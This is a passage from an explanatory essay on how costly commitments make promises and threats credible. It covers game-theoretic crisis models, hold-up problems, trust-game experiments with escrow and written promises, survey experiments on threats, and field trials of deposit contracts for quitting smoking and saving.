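Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. A leader who sinks costs incurs them whether or not the rival attacks, while a leader who ties her hands incurs none if the rival stays away. But if the rival attacks anyway, the leader who tied her hands fights a war she would otherwise have avoided. Fearon acknowledged a puzzle in these results, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't seem to hold in every real crisis.

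Slantchev argues that neither half of the model describes mobilization, which both sinks costs and ties hands. He notes that Fearon recognized in a footnote that mobilizing should raise the chance of winning, but did not build this into the model.

In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory and another may want to take it. The holder doesn't know what the territory is worth to the challenger, which could be anything from 0 to 100 (0 to 1 in Slantchev's version). The holder pays for an army, and the challenger then decides whether to pay for one and how large to make it. If it does, the holder can surrender the territory, attack or resist. If the holder resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. Each side's chance of winning a war depends mainly on its share of the total forces.

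Suppose the territory is worth 50 to the challenger, a war would cost it 35, and the holder has spent 7 on its army. If the challenger spends 10 on its own army, it has about a 59 percent chance of winning, so attacking would bring it 29 on average. That is less than the cost of the war, so it would back down if the holder resisted. If it spends 33, its chance of winning is about 82 percent and attacking would bring it 41 on average, so it would fight. The extra 23 is sunk by the time the challenger decides whether to fight, but the larger army makes fighting worthwhile.

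Slantchev works out what each side should do in this example when the holder values the territory at 60 and would lose 20 by fighting. The holder spends 7 on its army, and the challenger has to spend 33 to make the holder surrender. Challengers who value the territory at 33 or more spend the 33, but those who value it at less than about 42 are bluffing and would back down if the holder resisted. These bluffers make up 13 percent of the challengers who mobilize. The holder surrenders anyway because the other 87 percent would fight.

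Bluffing is possible here because challengers must pay for an army even when their threat succeeds. Resolved challengers therefore don't build a larger army than they need, and some unresolved challengers can afford to match it.

If war would cost the challenger only 1, the holder spends 25 on its army, and the challenger would need to spend 50 to make the holder surrender. Challengers who value the territory between 36 and 55 find this too expensive. They build a smaller army and fight, and the overall chance of war is 19 percent. In these cases, each side is willing to fight and knows that the other is too. Slantchev concludes that a credible threat can prevent war only if it also makes fighting unpleasant enough for the opponent.

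### When irreversibility hurts the promiser

#### The other side can renegotiate the price

The builder who buys the wall and roof sections expects the owner to pay him 70, with 60 as an advance and 10 when he finishes. But once the sections are in her yard, she can offer him only 20 in total. Finishing costs him 5 more and the sections are useless elsewhere, so he is better off accepting, even though he loses 35 on the whole job. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a builder who sees it coming won't buy the sections unless he has some protection.

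A contract may protect him if a court will enforce it quickly and cheaply. The owner could also put the 60 in escrow before he places the order, with instructions to release it on delivery. Both would then have something to lose by going back on the deal.

Sunk investment can also reassure people who fear that their own investment will be wasted. *Incurring Sunk Costs to Alleviate a Hold-up Problem* considers employees deciding whether to learn skills that are useful at only one firm. If the firm has already invested in a particular line of work, the employees can see what the firm is going to do and have more reason to learn the skills. The firm may therefore invest early, even when waiting would allow a better-informed decision.

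#### Circumstances can change

Waiting for more information can be valuable. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a ground survey will show that nobody can build on the owner's plot, in which case she will pay the builder nothing. If he waits for the survey before ordering the sections, he has a 70 percent chance of earning 15, or 10.5 on average. If he orders them now, he also has a 30 percent chance of losing 50, so he loses 4.5 on average.

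He gives up 15 on average by ordering early. The owner would have to pay him about 21 more if the house goes ahead to make him as willing to order now as to wait. That might be worth it to her if she has to give notice on her flat this week, but not if she can also wait for the survey.

#### The other side may not see the commitment

The wall and roof sections can reassure the owner only if she knows about them. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error in what she sees could remove the advantage of committing first.

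Suppose the owner relies on a photograph from the builder's supplier to decide whether to pay the advance, and the supplier occasionally sends the wrong one. If she is certain that the builder always orders the sections, she will treat a photograph of an empty yard as a mistake and pay him anyway. But then he can save 50 by not ordering them, take her advance and leave, so she can't be certain that he always orders them. If she expects him never to order them, she will treat a photograph of the sections as a mistake and refuse to pay, so he has no reason to order them.

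This argument considers only cases in which each player always does the same thing. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, notes that Bagwell's example has another solution if players can choose at random. In that solution, when errors are rare enough, the first player commits with a probability close to one, and the advantage of committing largely survives. According to *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment*, Güth, Ritzberger and Kirchsteiger (1998) showed that the advantage can survive in a similar way in a wide class of games with a finite number of choices. The same paper finds that this can fail when the value of a commitment depends on prices that other people set.

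The problem can also arise when observation is accurate but costs something. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of looking leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could look. An owner who is certain of what she will find has no reason to pay for an inspection, and a builder who knows she won't inspect has no reason to order anything. But the paper finds that commitment regains its value if people are not perfectly rational. This result seems the better guide to how an actual owner would behave, since she would probably be alarmed by an empty yard. The builder can also avoid much of the difficulty by having the sections delivered where the owner can't miss them.

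### Commitments that harden over time

Most models of commitment assume that one side makes a binding choice first. Caruana and Einav wanted to explain which side that would be. In their model, two players announce what they intend to do at a fixed deadline. They can change their minds as often as they like, but changing costs more as the deadline approaches, until neither would gain from it.

In their example, a rival is deciding whether to enter an established firm's market. The table shows the final payoffs, the established firm's first, before deducting what either side pays for any changes.

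| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Established firm doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Suppose a rival has announced that it will enter and a firm has announced that it will fight. Either can change course at any time from 0 to 20, at a cost equal to the time that has passed, so a change at time 4 costs 4. The firm would gain 3 by giving up the fight, so after time 3 this is no longer worth the cost. The rival would gain 10 by withdrawing, so withdrawing is worth the cost until time 10. Between those times the firm is committed and the rival isn't, so the rival withdraws.

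The firm can benefit from this without fighting. If the rival announces entry before time 5, the firm can switch to fighting at a cost of less than 5. The rival will then withdraw, and the firm will get 10 instead of 5. The rival foresees this and stays out. After time 5, entering would cost the rival more than the 3 it could gain. The firm therefore earns 12. If each side could choose only once and the firm moved first, it would have to commit to fighting and would earn 10. If the rival moved first, the firm would earn only 5.

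When both sides face the same switching costs, the one with less to gain from changing course becomes committed first. In some versions of the game, the incumbent prepares to fight only until entry has become too expensive for its rival. This temporary commitment is worth paying for because the rival's decision to stay out is permanent by then.

The model assumes that each side sees everything the other has done, and with more than two players the result can also depend on who moves when. But it shows why timing matters to someone relying on a promise. A builder who gradually buys materials for a house may be able to abandon the job cheaply in March but only at ruinous cost by August. If the owner gives up her flat in March, she is relying on a commitment the builder hasn't yet made.

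### Persisting because of the money already spent

So far the builder has ignored the 50 he spent on advertising. A less calculating builder might finish the house because he can't bear to have wasted the money. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect. Finishing costs him 20 more than leaving, so the effect would keep him building only if each wasted dollar felt like losing at least another 40 cents.

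Hong, Huang and Zhao (2019), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device*, suggested why honoring sunk costs might be useful. They modeled a person's decisions over time as a game between present and future selves. The person puts too much weight on immediate costs and so tends to abandon projects that would bring benefits later. By spending money now, the present self can signal to the future self that the person has a high chance of success, which gives the future self a reason to continue. In the model, people who have sunk more tend to be more likely to continue. They also ran a laboratory experiment and found behavior consistent with the model.

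If this is right, sunk spending can help people keep promises to themselves even when it doesn't change the remaining cost. Someone who pays for a year at the gym may go more often because the payment reminds them that they once thought they were likely to get fit. The model doesn't show that the same spending would hold a builder to his promise when he is offered a better job.

Field evidence for the sunk-cost effect is mixed. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, gave randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, buyers who had paid full price went to about four plays, while those with a discount went to a little over three. There was no clear difference in the second half, so the effect seems to have faded within months.

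Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, separated the effect of paying more from differences between people who are willing to pay more and those who aren't. They sold a water-purification product door to door in Zambia at randomly chosen prices, then gave some buyers a surprise discount. Households that had agreed to a higher price were more likely to use the product. But among households that had agreed to the same price, the researchers found no consistent evidence that those who paid more used it more.

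The sunk-cost effect is a weak basis for trusting someone else's promise. An owner who relied on it would have to guess how much her builder hates waste, and the builder could sell the firm to someone who never spent the money. Observers may still take sunk spending seriously, as members of the Israeli Knesset did in the survey by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues.

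## Laboratory and survey experiments on costly promises

Experimenters can set the gain from breaking a promise and decide at random who may post a bond, neither of which is possible when studying real contracts. They usually use the trust game, which is Raub's game between a trustor and a trustee played for small sums of money.

### Money in escrow

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, used a simple version of the game. The trustor has £2, which she can keep or give to the trustee. If she gives it to him, it grows to £8, and he either splits it evenly with her or keeps it all. Keeping it all earns him £4 more than splitting it, so a trustor who thinks he cares only about money keeps her £2.

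In some versions the trustee could first put money in escrow. He always lost it if he kept the £8 and always got it back otherwise, so the incentive condition requires only that the bond exceed £4. Nobody received the forfeited money, so the bond never compensated the trustor. Some trustees could post nothing or £3, and others could post nothing, £3 or £6. In two further versions a computer set the amount.

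Most of the participants were undergraduates in London and Exeter. They played five rounds without escrow and then ten rounds of one version, meeting a different partner in each of the ten. The table shows the results of those ten rounds.

| Money in escrow | Who set the amount | Largest amount possible | Trustors who trusted | Trustees who then split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No escrow in this version | None | 40% | 41% |
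| £0 | Trustee | £3 | 14% | 0% |
| £0 | Computer | £3 | 21% | 16% |
| £3 | Trustee | £3 | 59% | 39% |
| £3 | Computer | £3 | 59% | 43% |
| £3 | Trustee | £6 | 23% | 38% |
| £3 | Computer | £6 | 32% | 35% |
| £6 | Trustee | £6 | 92% | 97% |
| £6 | Computer | £6 | 100% | 95% |

When trustees put £6 in escrow, nearly all trustors trusted them and nearly all of these trustees split the money. The trustees earned an average of about £3.60 a round, compared with about £2.55 in the version without escrow, and their trustors earned about £3.75 instead of £1.85.

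The bond worked mainly by making it financially worthwhile for trustees to keep their word. In the rounds where the computer set the amount, 95 percent of trustees split when it imposed £6 on them, almost the same share as among those who chose £6. Imposing the bond on everyone would have achieved much less if it had worked only by attracting trustees who would have split anyway.

When trustees could post a £6 bond, they did so 76 percent of the time. It is a little surprising that the figure wasn't higher, because an honest trustee didn't have to borrow the money or worry about losing it unfairly. Trustees who posted less earned only about £1 a round, since few trustors relied on them. Real promisers face both problems, so they would presumably be less willing than these students to post a sufficient bond.

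The £3 bond affected trustors more than trustees. When £3 was the largest bond possible, 59 percent of trustors relied on it, compared with 40 percent who trusted in the version without escrow. But trustees were about as likely to keep the money as without a bond. Trustors who relied on a £3 bond got back £1.60 to £1.70 on average for their £2, so they would have done better to keep their money. Trust declined over the ten rounds, which suggests that trustors gradually learned this.

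Trustors also judged a bond by what other amounts were possible. When £3 was the maximum, 59 percent of them trusted a trustee who posted it, but only 23 percent did when the trustee could have posted £6. Their caution is reasonable if a trustee who turns down the larger bond is probably planning to keep the money, but trustors were also wary when the computer had set the bond at £3, which gave them no information about the trustee's plans. In both cases, trustees split the money almost as often as when £3 was the maximum.

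Bracht and Feltovich describe a similar result with a different kind of guarantee. In an experiment by James Andreoni, trustees could promise "satisfaction guaranteed", which let a disappointed trustor undo the deal. Trust and repayment were highest after a binding guarantee and lowest when the trustee could have offered a guarantee but didn't, lower even than in a game without guarantees. Once bonds or guarantees are available, people who don't offer them may find it harder to be believed.

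Removing the option of breach can also make a promise more credible. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995), described by Bracht and Feltovich, a "peasant" decided how much to invest and a "dictator" decided how much of the proceeds to take. When the dictator had to fix his share before the peasant invested, both earned much more on average.

The escrow results depend on perfect enforcement. If trustees who kept the £8 had lost their escrow less than two thirds of the time, the average loss from a £6 bond would have been below £4, making it insufficient, like the £3 bond. With a 5 percent chance of wrongful forfeiture, the £6 bond would have been sufficient only if the chance of losing it after a breach were at least about 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for the builder in the earlier example. The experiment therefore supports the weak claim under conditions that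 few contracts meet.

It also leaves out compensation, which other experiments suggest is important. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, tested Raub's hostage model in several experiments and found support for both its predictions and maximin strategies, which choose the option with the best worst case. For a trustor, the worst case is that the trustee takes her money and forfeits the hostage. A trustor using a maximin strategy will therefore trust him only if receiving the hostage would leave her no worse off than if she had stayed away, however much he would lose. This may be one reason compensation had such a strong effect on trust in the experiments Raub reviewed.

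### Promises without a bond

Many people keep promises they could break without penalty. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran a trust game at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which some trustees could first write the trustor a message. If the trustor stayed out, each player got $5. If she trusted, the trustee could take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave her $12 unless it came up 1. If she got nothing, she couldn't tell whether he had cheated or the die had come up 1. The pair played only once, so he had no reputation to protect.

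A selfish trustee would take the $14 whatever he had written. Without messages, 44 percent of trustees chose to roll the die and 56 percent of trustors trusted them. When trustees could write messages, those figures rose to 67 and 74 percent. In a version where the players got $7 each if the trustor stayed out, which made trusting less attractive, messages from trustees raised the share who rolled from 25 to 49 percent. When the trustor wrote the message instead, trustees cooperated no more than without messages.

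Promises seem to account for much of the difference. Across the two versions in which trustees could write, 79 percent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise. Trustors relied on 79 percent of the promises and earned more on average by doing so. Some of the gap in roll rates may exist because people who already intended to cooperate had more reason to promise. But this kind of selection can't explain the overall rise in cooperation when messages were possible.

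A written promise in California was therefore a more reliable sign that the trustee would cooperate than a £3 bond was in London and Exeter, although trustees in both games stood to gain 4 by cheating. The comparison is rough because the British students played repeatedly, with trustees becoming less cooperative over the rounds, and couldn't write to each other. Neither experiment let trustees combine a written promise with a bond, so neither measured how much a bond adds to a promise that most people would keep anyway.

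#### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of letting someone down. In their model, a trustee who takes the $14 feels guilt in proportion to what he thinks the trustor expected to get. If he rolls, she gets $10 on average. Let τ be how likely he thinks she considered it that he would roll, and γ his sensitivity to guilt. Taking the money is then worth 14 − 10γτ to him and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls if

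10γτ > 4.

Suppose γ is 0.5. If the trustee thinks the trustor puts the chance that he will roll at 60 percent, his guilt from not rolling would be 3, and he takes the $14. If he has promised to roll and thinks she now puts the chance at 90 percent, his guilt would be 4.5, and he rolls. On this account, guilt is a reversal cost, and a promise increases it by raising the other person's expectations.

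The researchers asked trustees to guess what trustors expected of them, and in every version of the game those who cooperated by rolling gave higher guesses. But Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that trustees' intentions could explain their guesses, rather than the reverse, because people who intend to cooperate may assume that others can predict it. Trustees might roll because they care about keeping their word, whatever anyone expects.

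To separate the two explanations, Vanberg had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange messages in pairs before they knew which of them would decide how to divide the money. He then switched partners in half of the pairs. The person deciding knew about the switch and could read the messages the new partner had received from someone else. The new partner knew only that a switch was possible. Partners who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect cooperation, whether or not they faced the person who had made it.

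Vanberg tested whether people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, in which case they should honor a stranger's promise as readily as their own. Deciders who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner kept it 73 percent of the time. Those who had made a promise but now faced a partner who had received one from someone else cooperated 54 percent of the time. Deciders' guesses about what the partner expected were nearly the same in both cases, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word for its own sake.

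This may matter when responsibility for a promise changes hands. If the builder sells his firm, the new proprietor is in much the same position as Vanberg's switched deciders, because the owner is relying on a promise that someone else made. The new proprietor may feel less obliged to keep it than the first builder did.

Merely stating a promise may not be enough, however. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) reports a later experiment in which trustees could send only a fixed statement promising to cooperate, or nothing. People behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. A person who disliked lying should have felt bound by the fixed statement too. The researchers found some sign of such a dislike, but most of their evidence favored guilt as the explanation. Trustees may not think that a ready-made sentence raises anyone's expectations much. If so, a standard clause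 that everyone signs could bind people less than a promise in their own words.

Participants might also keep promises because a researcher is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the original experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to keep experimenters from linking decisions to participants. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results, which suggests that the motive came from the participants themselves.

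In longer relationships, people can also judge a partner by past behavior. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts*, an experiment in which players could send each other tokens, confirmed an earlier finding that this behavior has more influence than nonbinding pledges. These players are closer to the position of an owner who can look at a builder's previous houses.

The temptation in these games was small, and a student who gives up $4 to keep a promise might not give up $15,000. Bracht and Feltovich note that trust games with stakes as large as two weeks' income have shown the usual pattern, in which some people trust and some repay. But those were plain trust games, so they don't show whether promises remain effective as the gain from breaking them grows.

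### Penalties that displace goodwill

If people keep some promises out of goodwill, a penalty could do harm by weakening that motive. Suppose a trustee would gain £4 by keeping the money, but would give up £5 to avoid feeling guilty about it, so he splits the money. Now suppose a £3 penalty makes the decision seem purely commercial, and he no longer feels guilty. He keeps the money, because he gains £4 and loses only £3. A £6 penalty would make him split it again, so his promise is credible with no penalty or a large one, but not with a small one.

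This effect, called crowding out, would be a problem for the strong claim, because raising the monetary cost of reversal from nothing to £3 would make the promise less credible. Bracht and Feltovich summarize a review by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, which found that people cooperate more than selfish players would when no rules require it, but behave much like selfish players when outsiders impose rules.

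In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) studied a trust game in which trustors said how much they wanted back, and some could also threaten to fine a trustee who returned less. Trustees returned less when the trustor threatened the fine than when no fine was possible. They returned most when the trustor could have threatened it and chose not to. A trustee may take the threat as a sign of distrust or greed, and the decision not to use it as a kindness.

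The trustor's motives can't be the whole explanation. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by Daniel Houser and colleagues in which the results were similar whether the threat came from the trustor or at random from a computer. Trustees facing a weak penalty often returned nothing, while those facing a strong one returned exactly what the trustor had requested. Trustees facing no penalty typically returned something, but less than requested.

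In these experiments, somebody else threatened the trustee. A bond that he posts himself might seem less insulting, and the evidence of displacement from the escrow experiment is indeed weak. Bracht and Feltovich found that across all the rounds in which a trustee could not post enough, or the computer had set too little, trustors trusted 38 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the version without escrow. Trustees split 36 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent. These differences were mostly not statistically significant.

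In the version with a maximum of £3, trustees whose escrow the computer had set at zero split only 16 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent in the game without escrow. This could mean that the existence of bonds weakens people's sense of obligation when no bond is in force. However, the evidence comes from only 31 decisions, and trustees with £3 in escrow split about as often as those in the game without escrow.

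Weak bonds wasted money, because trustees who kept the £8 forfeited their £3 bond and nobody received it. With weak bonds, the players together obtained about 27 percent of the possible gain from trusting each other, compared with 40 percent without escrow. Paying forfeited bonds to the trustor would avoid this waste but risk false accusations.

*The effects of contracts on interpersonal trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002) studied what happens when a binding arrangement ends. Participants who had cooperated under binding contracts trusted each other much less once contracts were no longer available. Those who had used nonbinding contracts didn't show the same drop. The researchers' explanation is that people attributed a partner's cooperation to the contract if it was binding, and to the partner's character if it wasn't.

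This inference is sensible, because when nearly everyone with £6 in escrow splits the money, a trustor who sees her partner split learns almost nothing about what he would do without the bond. Similarly, an owner whose builder finishes her house under a large bond has little more reason than before to hire him again without a bond.

Displacement isn't inevitable. Bracht and Feltovich cite Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004), who found none in their experiment and concluded that formal arrangements can sometimes support informal norms. The risk seems greatest when a penalty is too small to make keeping the promise worthwhile, since it then does little to offset any loss of goodwill it causes. A promiser who can't afford a large enough bond might sometimes do better to give his word without one.

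### What observers believe

The games measure trust by what people do with their own money. Survey experiments can instead vary the kind of cost while keeping the rest of the story the same. Quek did this in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. All read that country X had threatened to go to war if country Z didn't withdraw from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four kinds of cost and to a cost level of 0 (costless), 2 or 10 (extremely costly). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

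| Kind of cost | Average rating at zero cost | At low cost (2) | At high cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs each made the threat clearly more credible than no cost did. High installment costs also raised credibility, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Among low costs, only reducible ones helped, where X had already paid and would get the money back by carrying out the threat. For the other three kinds, the average rating was slightly lower at low cost than at zero cost, but these differences could also be due to chance.

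The incentive condition doesn't explain why a low returnable deposit should do better than a low penalty, because either one makes backing down worse than following through by 2. Quek conjectures that the prospect of getting money back may be an especially noticeable reason to act, whether the sum is large or small. Psychologists have found that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain, and respondents may expect governments to do the same. Respondents may also have doubted that X would ever pay the penalty, even though the story said it would.

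Another possible explanation is that a small cost looks halfhearted. Fearon suggested that a leader who sends a small signal when she could have sent a large one may reveal that she isn't very resolved. Quek's respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so a cost of 2 may have seemed halfhearted to them, much as £3 in escrow did when trustees could have posted £6. But this can't explain why the deposit of 2 was the exception, since it was just as small.

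The wording of the stories may account for part of the difference. A threat with a cost of zero is the same threat in every story, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 in the deposit story to 4.45 in the penalty story. Quek assigned people at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The deposit started with the lowest rating and so had the most room to rise. At low cost it scored 4.04, slightly below the penalty's 4.18, and at high cost the two were almost equal. The survey is therefore better evidence that respondents reacted to the size of a deposit than that they found deposits more convincing than penalties.

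It is also unclear whether respondents were applying the weak claim, which predicts that a penalty matters only once it exceeds the gain from breach. The pattern for tied-hands costs fits that prediction, but the story didn't say how much X would save by avoiding a war, so respondents couldn't work out whether a cost of 2 or 10 was enough. Sunk costs followed a similar pattern, although they can't give X a reason to fight. Respondents who found X more credible after a high sunk cost may have reasoned that only a determined country would pay it.

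#### Threats and promises

Every respondent judged a threat of war, so the results may not carry over to promises. A threat succeeds when the other side gives way, and the speaker then doesn't have to carry it out. In the deposit story, X got its money back only by carrying out the threat, so it would apparently lose the deposit if Z withdrew peacefully, even though the threat had worked. Quek, comparing the four kinds of cost, notes that signaling with a fully recoverable deposit is free if the two sides fight and costly if the opponent never challenges.

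A deposit on a promise doesn't have this drawback. The builder gets his money back by finishing the house, which is also what the owner wants. This makes a returnable deposit better suited to promises than to threats, but observers may not respond to it the same way in both cases. The owner would like to believe her builder, for example, while a country facing a threat may prefer to think that its opponent is bluffing.

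#### When the observers have money at stake

In an earlier study, published in 2016, Quek examined sunk costs in games played for money. Some participants sent threats and others decided whether to give way. Quek randomly gave some senders more reason to carry out their threats, and let senders pay a small, unrecoverable cost. In theory, only the senders with more reason to follow through should have paid it, and receivers should have given way to those who did.

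Roughly as the theory predicts, senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, so payment was informative about a sender's resolve. But receivers were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Even a costless threat made 51 percent of receivers give way in an online version and 56 percent in a laboratory version at MIT.

The £3 bond had the opposite result. Trustors responded to it even though it made almost no difference to how trustees behaved, whereas the receivers here did not respond to a cost that did reflect the senders' motives. In both cases, how a cost changed people's beliefs was a poor guide to how it changed behaviour or to what it revealed. When someone spends money to be believed, the audience may therefore not draw the conclusion that follows from the theory.

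The 2016 games don't necessarily contradict the later surveys. The games used a cost of 2 on the same scale from 0 to 10, and a sunk cost of 2 didn't make a threat more credible in the surveys either. Receivers in the games might have responded to a cost of 10.

Findings from students and online volunteers would matter less if experienced politicians judged signals differently. The survey of Israeli Knesset members by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) is useful because some politicians in their position have to assess real threats and promises. Quek reports that the politicians responded to sunk costs and tied hands in much the same way as a national sample. But they judged hypothetical signals and lost nothing if they were wrong, whereas the receivers in Quek's experiment played for money and ignored a small sunk cost.

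## Field trials in which people stake their own money

Promises in laboratory games last a few minutes. To study promises that take months to keep, such as quitting smoking or saving for school fees, researchers have used deposit contracts, in which a person hands over money, gets it back if they reach a goal and loses it otherwise. In Quek's terms, the deposit is a reducible cost.

People in these trials usually make promises to themselves, so the trials measure how many are willing to stake money and how often they succeed, not whether anyone else believes them.

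### Most people decline

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, describe a trial with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Smokers could open it with 50 pesos (about $1) and add money for six months, but couldn't withdraw any. Those who then passed a urine test got all their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 83 people, or 11 percent, signed up.

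*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 2,538 American smokers to the usual help with quitting, a reward program or a deposit program. The smokers were employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their friends and relatives. The reward programs paid about $800 to people if saliva tests confirmed that they had stayed off cigarettes for six months. The deposit programs required $150 at the start and returned it, with about $650 more, to people who quit. Ninety percent of the smokers assigned to a reward program accepted it, but only 14 percent of those assigned to a deposit program did.

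A smoker who was sure of quitting would have made about $650 by paying the deposit. Declining it doesn't by itself show whether a smoker doubted that they would quit, disliked risking their own money or didn't have $150 to spare.

More people accept a commitment when they can't lose the money outright. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of the same Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and differed only in restricting withdrawals, yet 28 percent of the clients opened one.

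*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) compared a locked account of this kind with a stricter one, also in the southern Philippines. Customers with the stricter account promised to make a fixed deposit every week or two. They chose their own penalty, which went to charity if they fell three deposits behind. John offered each account to a separate, randomly chosen group, and 42 percent accepted the locked account and 27 percent the stricter one. The stricter account's larger opening deposit may explain part of the gap. Another 45 people signed up for the stricter account but never paid it.

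John also compared take-up and success in earlier studies. In one of them, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) let people stake money on never going 14 days without visiting the gym. The table combines her figures for that study with the results of the other trials.

| Trial | What people risked | Accepted the offer | Kept the promise, among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and colleagues, smoking | Their savings in the account | 11% | 34% |
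| Halpern and colleagues, smoking | $150, plus the chance of a reward | 14% | 52% |
| Royer and colleagues, exercise | $58 on average | 12% | 63% |
| John, regular saving | A penalty they chose | 27% | 45% |
| Ashraf and colleagues, locked savings | Access to their savings | 28% | 10% of those who chose a target amount |

The success rates aren't comparable across rows, since visiting a gym once a fortnight is much easier than giving up cigarettes.

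Take-up also depends on details that have little to do with the penalty. In the Philippine smoking trial, 12 percent of smokers signed up when a bank employee would collect deposits weekly, compared with 4 percent when they would have to go to a branch. People also seem more willing to risk money they haven't yet received. In Frank Schilbach's alcohol study, summarized by John, 49 percent of participants chose to make a payment conditional on passing an alcohol test when this choice was free, and 32 percent did when it cost them something.

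Giné and colleagues point out that the 11 percent of smokers who accepted a deposit contract is similar to the share who use nicotine patches or gum. But it is low compared with the majority of smokers in their trial who said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives.

### The effect on everyone and the effect on the willing

A deposit can work well for people who accept it and still achieve little overall. In the CVS trial, 10.2 percent of everyone offered a deposit stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 15.7 percent of those offered a reward and 6.0 percent of those who got only the usual help. But among people who accepted the offer, 52 percent of those who paid a deposit quit, compared with 17 percent of those in the reward group.

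This second comparison exaggerates the effect of deposits, because people willing to put down $150 were probably already keener to quit. Random assignment makes it possible to correct for this. Of every 1,000 smokers offered a deposit, about 102 would quit, compared with 60 of every 1,000 given the usual help. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, all 42 extra quitters must be among the 137 who accepted. The deposit program therefore raised their chance of quitting by about 31 percentage points. The same calculation for rewards gives 97 extra quitters among the 900 who accepted, or about 11 points.

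These two figures still describe different groups, since most of the 900 would have turned down a deposit. A fair comparison needs the success rate the 137 would have had with a reward, which nobody could observe. Halpern and colleagues estimated it by assuming that anyone who would accept a deposit would also accept a reward. They estimated that deposits beat rewards by 13 percentage points in this group (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 23).

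That estimate depends on how much keener these people were to quit than people who would accept only a reward. The researchers put their odds of quitting at about nine times as high. Deposits remain clearly better unless the true figure is above 12.5, but the margin of error extended to 23. Deposits therefore probably did better than rewards among people willing to accept either, though this is not certain.

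If deposits did work better, the size of the stake doesn't explain why. In the programs for individuals, participants were $800 better off if they quit than if they kept smoking, whether or not $150 of that had been their own money, so the incentive condition gives no reason to expect a difference. Halpern and colleagues think deposits worked better because people try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. This resembles Quek's conjecture about why even a low returnable deposit made a threat more credible.

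For an employer who wants as many people as possible to quit smoking, rewards were the better choice, although they cost more per person who quit. Deposits would have matched them only if about 32 percent of smokers had accepted and the extra participants had responded as strongly as the 14 percent who did accept, which seems unlikely. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested testing whether a smaller deposit would attract more people without losing its effect. The organizers could keep the total at $800 by raising the reward as they cut the deposit. Someone who has to fund the whole penalty can't do this, so a smaller deposit would give them a weaker incentive.

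#### When the stricter commitment wins

In John's savings trial, people offered the stricter account saved more on average than those offered the locked account, even though fewer accepted it. By their goal dates, about four months later on average, those offered the stricter account had saved 429 pesos more at the bank than a control group, and those offered the locked account had saved 148 pesos more. The control group had saved almost nothing.

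John estimates that the stricter account raised savings by 1,392 pesos for each person who opened one, compared with 303 pesos for the locked account. The larger effect more than made up for the stricter account's lower take-up. In the CVS trial, deposits had about three times the effect of rewards for each person who accepted, but fewer than a sixth as many people accepted deposits. How strict a commitment should be therefore depends on how many people a stricter one would drive away.

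Individual customers' results varied widely around the averages. In John's trial, 51 people with the stricter account made every planned deposit, while 63 defaulted, most almost immediately. Ashraf and colleagues found that the offer of a locked account raised savings by 411 pesos after a year, or about 80 percent of what customers had saved before. But the estimate was imprecise, and about half of those who opened an account never added to the opening deposit. Of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within the year.

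#### How far to trust the smoking result

Smokers in the Philippines who were offered the account were also 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test at 12 months, depending on how Giné and colleagues counted those who weren't tested. By then the bank had returned or given away all the money, so nobody had a financial reason to cheat. The result suggests that a temporary commitment can have a lasting effect.

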